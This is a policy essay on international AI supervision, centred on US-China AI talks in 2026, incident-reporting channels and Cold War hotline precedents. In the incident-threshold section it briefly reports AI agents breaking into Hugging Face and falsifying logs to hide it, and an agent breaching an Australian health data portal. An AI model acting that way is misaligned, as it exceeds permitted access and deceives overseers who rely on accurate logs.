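The states that signed the Call have a motive to act because they bear the risks of models they do not control, but most lack the power to stop a training run. The United States and China have that power, but each fears the other more than it fears its own developers. The companies could slow down immediately, and their leaders say they want to, but each would lose customers to any competitor that carried on.

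Market access is the main way for states that want international supervision to gain some power. Mottley would use the terms of purchasing contracts, and Macron would use access to customers in Europe. Neither approach could do much about models that a government keeps for its own army or a company keeps for its own research.

### One agency or many bodies

Many leaders who want more supervision do not insist on a single agency. Stubb wants to keep options open so that nobody rejects a body merely because it belongs to the UN. Støre hopes the G7 and the G20, a forum of the largest economies, will take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the forefront of its 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

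The argument for overlapping bodies is that each existing forum lacks something another can supply. The UN includes nearly every state, but the United States and China can veto action in its Security Council. The G7 includes the United States but not China, and the G20 includes both but leaves out countries like Barbados. Safety institutes can test a model but cannot order anyone to withdraw it. If one forum stalls, work can continue in another, as it did when the OPCW took over identifying chemical attackers in Syria after Russia's veto at the UN. Nuclear history also supports this argument, since the single authority that Baruch proposed was never created, while the IAEA and the separate treaties between the superpowers did useful work.

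Overlap also has drawbacks. A small government cannot send its few specialists to every meeting, and a company can follow whichever standard is least strict. Rivalry could also turn overlapping bodies into exclusive blocs, and the State Department's draft letter to its partners could have that effect.

Several bodies can easily share a test or an incident scale, because a state that adopts a good standard benefits whatever other states do. But a government that holds back and gives up a possible lead needs to know that its main rival is doing the same, and even ten organisations could not confirm this without inspectors in both countries.

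## The direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China did not join the Call for Control, but they talk to each other about AI. By 5 December 2026 they had announced one shared principle, one regular dialogue and one channel for reporting incidents. American officials have also described an understanding on AI in military decisions, but no text of it exists. None of these agreements limits what either country may build or involves an outside body.

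### From Woodside to Washington

Formal talks began under President Biden. He and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, has complained that American technical experts came to talk about safety while their Chinese counterparts concentrated on export controls.

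In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American record quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026). The statement covers only the decision itself. A president could make it personally and still act on a false warning from an AI system that analyses radar data. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute calls the statement an important point of agreement, but sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into their nuclear systems.

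Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and the two governments described each meeting differently.

| Meeting | American account of AI | Chinese account of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | Not in the fact sheet. Trump spoke of possible "guardrails" | Not in the first summary. Four days later a spokesman announced a government dialogue |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents |
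| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans must be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Nothing on military decisions |

The White House left AI out of its fact sheet on the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which covered aircraft, beef and rare earths. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he answered "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then announced that the two governments would begin a dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* appeared.

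The preparations for September were just as unclear. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks* reports that two sources told Reuters that talks on AI safety would take place in mid-September, while a White House official denied that any were planned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng then spent about eight hours in New York discussing, among other things, how the countries could notify each other of AI incidents. On the day of the summit, Trump ruled out negotiating limits on AI. He preferred to leave it "exactly where it is" and wrote that China felt the same, according to Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi, standing beside him at the White House, put AI first among the subjects the two countries should discuss.

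### The September texts

The September agreement is the only one of 2026 that both governments put in writing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has two sentences on the dialogue and one on the channel. The American fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), matches them closely. In both, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange was due in or by November.

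The texts differ on what to call the technology. According to the White House, the two presidents agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". China's list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general, not in researchers' stricter sense. The difference could matter if officials write rules for the channel, because an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers would not count as super intelligence in the stricter sense.

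Each government also published points that the other left out. The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, includes the statement that AI "must be kept under human control". The American list omits this statement but includes Trump's argument for three-way arms control talks with Russia, which is missing from China's list. The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

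Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names the office that would respond. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent described the channel as one the two countries were still establishing. He expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Reuters, VOA and Global Times did not mention one in their reports on the Shenzhen meeting.

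### Shenzhen and the unwritten military understanding

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but he did not list any.

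VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. In the account by China's state news agency, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi calls for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't confirm it.

Even if Beijing accepts Bessent's account, his two versions would have different effects. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but few commanders would call one drone strike a major operation, so only the first version would forbid it. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of 2024. An officer who approves a target from a machine's list every few seconds is involved in the decision but hardly in control of it. The 2024 statement covers a narrower subject, but it is firmer and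 in writing.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had thinned out the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The most pressing issue is a trade truce that expires on 10 January. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) expect stability and ceremony but little progress.

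### Red lines, a definition and a military hotline

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more specific ideas shortly before the September summit. Both belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals.

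Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its most important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to set up a military hotline for AI incidents and to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, since otherwise both could use the phrase while giving their machines very different amounts of autonomy. None of these measures involves inspectors in laboratories or data centres, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

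Jiang worries that automated defences could fight each other before anyone understands what is happening. Suppose an American AI system notices suspicious traffic and disables the Chinese server it came from. A Chinese system classifies this as an attack and responds, and within minutes officials in both capitals have to decide whether the other government has begun a war. One side could use a hotline to explain that the first move was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

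The record of the existing military line between the two countries is not encouraging. Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to answer until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days. A cyber exchange could be over by then. Sisson's rule, under which a system needs a person's permission to strike back, would therefore do more in the first minutes than Jiang's hotline, because it gives both sides time to talk.

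Violations of her rule would be hard to prove, because the traces of a cyberattack rarely reveal whether a person or a machine gave the order. Violations of a ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would be easier to identify, because any intrusion would break it. But both armed forces may want to keep the option of such attacks in wartime, and her rule would allow them with human approval.

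### The hotline of 1963

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because communication had been too slow during the Cuban missile crisis the year before, when American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. The hotline carried typed text instead of voice so that each side could translate carefully and think before replying.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Soviet commanders could compare the message with what the aircraft then did.

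In an AI incident, the other government would have much less to compare. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that the 1963 hotline worked partly because both governments knew what a nuclear incident was, and that Washington and Beijing have no shared definition of an AI incident.

A message on such a line is worth only as much as the difficulty of lying. Suppose Beijing discovers an intrusion and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Washington calls to say that it was an accident. If Washington would always call after an accident, but would also tell this story after 80 percent of real attacks, the call raises the chance of an accident only from 50 to

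0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 percent.

Suppose Washington calls about an incident before Beijing has noticed it. An attacker would seldom reveal its own operation, so perhaps only 5 percent of attacks would come with such a call, and the chance that the incident was an accident rises to 95 percent. The channel is therefore most useful to a government that reports its own accidents early.

A government can report an AI incident early only if it knows about it. Technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, which the United States lacks at the federal level. They would then have to agree on a threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the focus to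 be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital. In the July breach of Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into the platform and falsified logs to hide it. Washington would have had to report this breach to Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but perhaps not under Chan's.

### Rules for ships that meet

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other, without limiting the size of either fleet or where it could sail. The ships had been harassing one another for years, and in 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and stop aiming guns and missile launchers at passing ships in mock attacks. The two navies remained rivals, but they reported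 incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss complaints.

The agreement suited two mutually distrustful governments because captains could follow its rules without consulting their capitals, and each crew could see whether the other complied. It also kept complaints out of the politics of the day by leaving them to naval officers. But its navigation rules could not settle the two governments' disagreement over the law of the sea. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters where Moscow denied that the American ships had a right to sail.

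Equivalent rules for AI would require agents and the people who run them to leave certain systems alone, stop when asked, and keep logs. A warship can be identified by its flag, but an agent can attack through rented servers in a third country, so its victim may not know who is responsible. The two governments would first need a way to identify agents, and neither has proposed one.

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They have no means of verification or enforcement, and they change neither the balance of AI power nor the payoffs of restraint and racing. They address a separate danger, that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. Neither rival gains if its own malfunction starts a war, so each has a reason to be honest about malfunctions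 that it lacks when reporting how many chips it owns.

### A realistic start or a closed room

One argument for starting with the two powers is that only they could make restraint effective. Another, made by a participant named Edelman in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), is that shared interest can sustain talks where trust is missing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a deliberately modest version, in which the two countries exchange technical practices but do not negotiate. The exchange would cover cyber threats, misuse for weapons and reliability failures, and leave out export controls, open models and access to American systems. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts.

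This agenda avoids the subjects most likely to wreck the talks, including chips, which Beijing has most wanted to discuss. Washington tightened its chip controls again on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. If McGuire is right that China's first priority is catching up, its delegates may have little reason to say much in a meeting that excludes those controls. He doubts that China will negotiate in good faith and thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still sees some use in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks. Beijing also has reason for doubt, since Bessent said in May that Washington was able to talk "because we are in the lead".

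The Tribune objects that Washington and Beijing have "built a private room for themselves" while other countries ask for common rules. It notes that the channel has no means of verification and excludes the other 191 UN members. It worries more that talks about stability between two powers will turn into rules for everybody. Harm also reaches countries outside the channel. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, and nothing agreed in September would oblige Washington to warn Canberra of another such breach.

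The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports both sides of this argument. Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts in 1967, and without their agreement there would probably have been no treaty, but the treaty also let them keep their weapons. Other states won stronger promises on civilian technology and disarmament because they bargained before the text was final. The Tribune similarly advises India to use its leverage over the definitions of "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before Washington and Beijing fix them.

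As critics complain, the talks do not supervise anyone. At best, the exchange on testing could lead both countries to use the same methods, which would amount to shared standards, the lowest degree of supervision. It is uncertain whether the talks could lead to stronger supervision. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, capped missile launchers in 1972 and admitted each other's inspectors to missile plants only after 1987. The hotline did not cause the later treaties, and 24 years would be a long wait for a technology that changes every few months.

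Other governments could still benefit from a channel between Washington and Beijing. The two could publish their definition of an incident, and others could adopt it and send their own warnings on the same scale. Sharing the incident reports would be harder. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. A report on a serious accident might expose a weakness in a leading laboratory, so third countries would probably hear least about the incidents that most worried Washington and Beijing.
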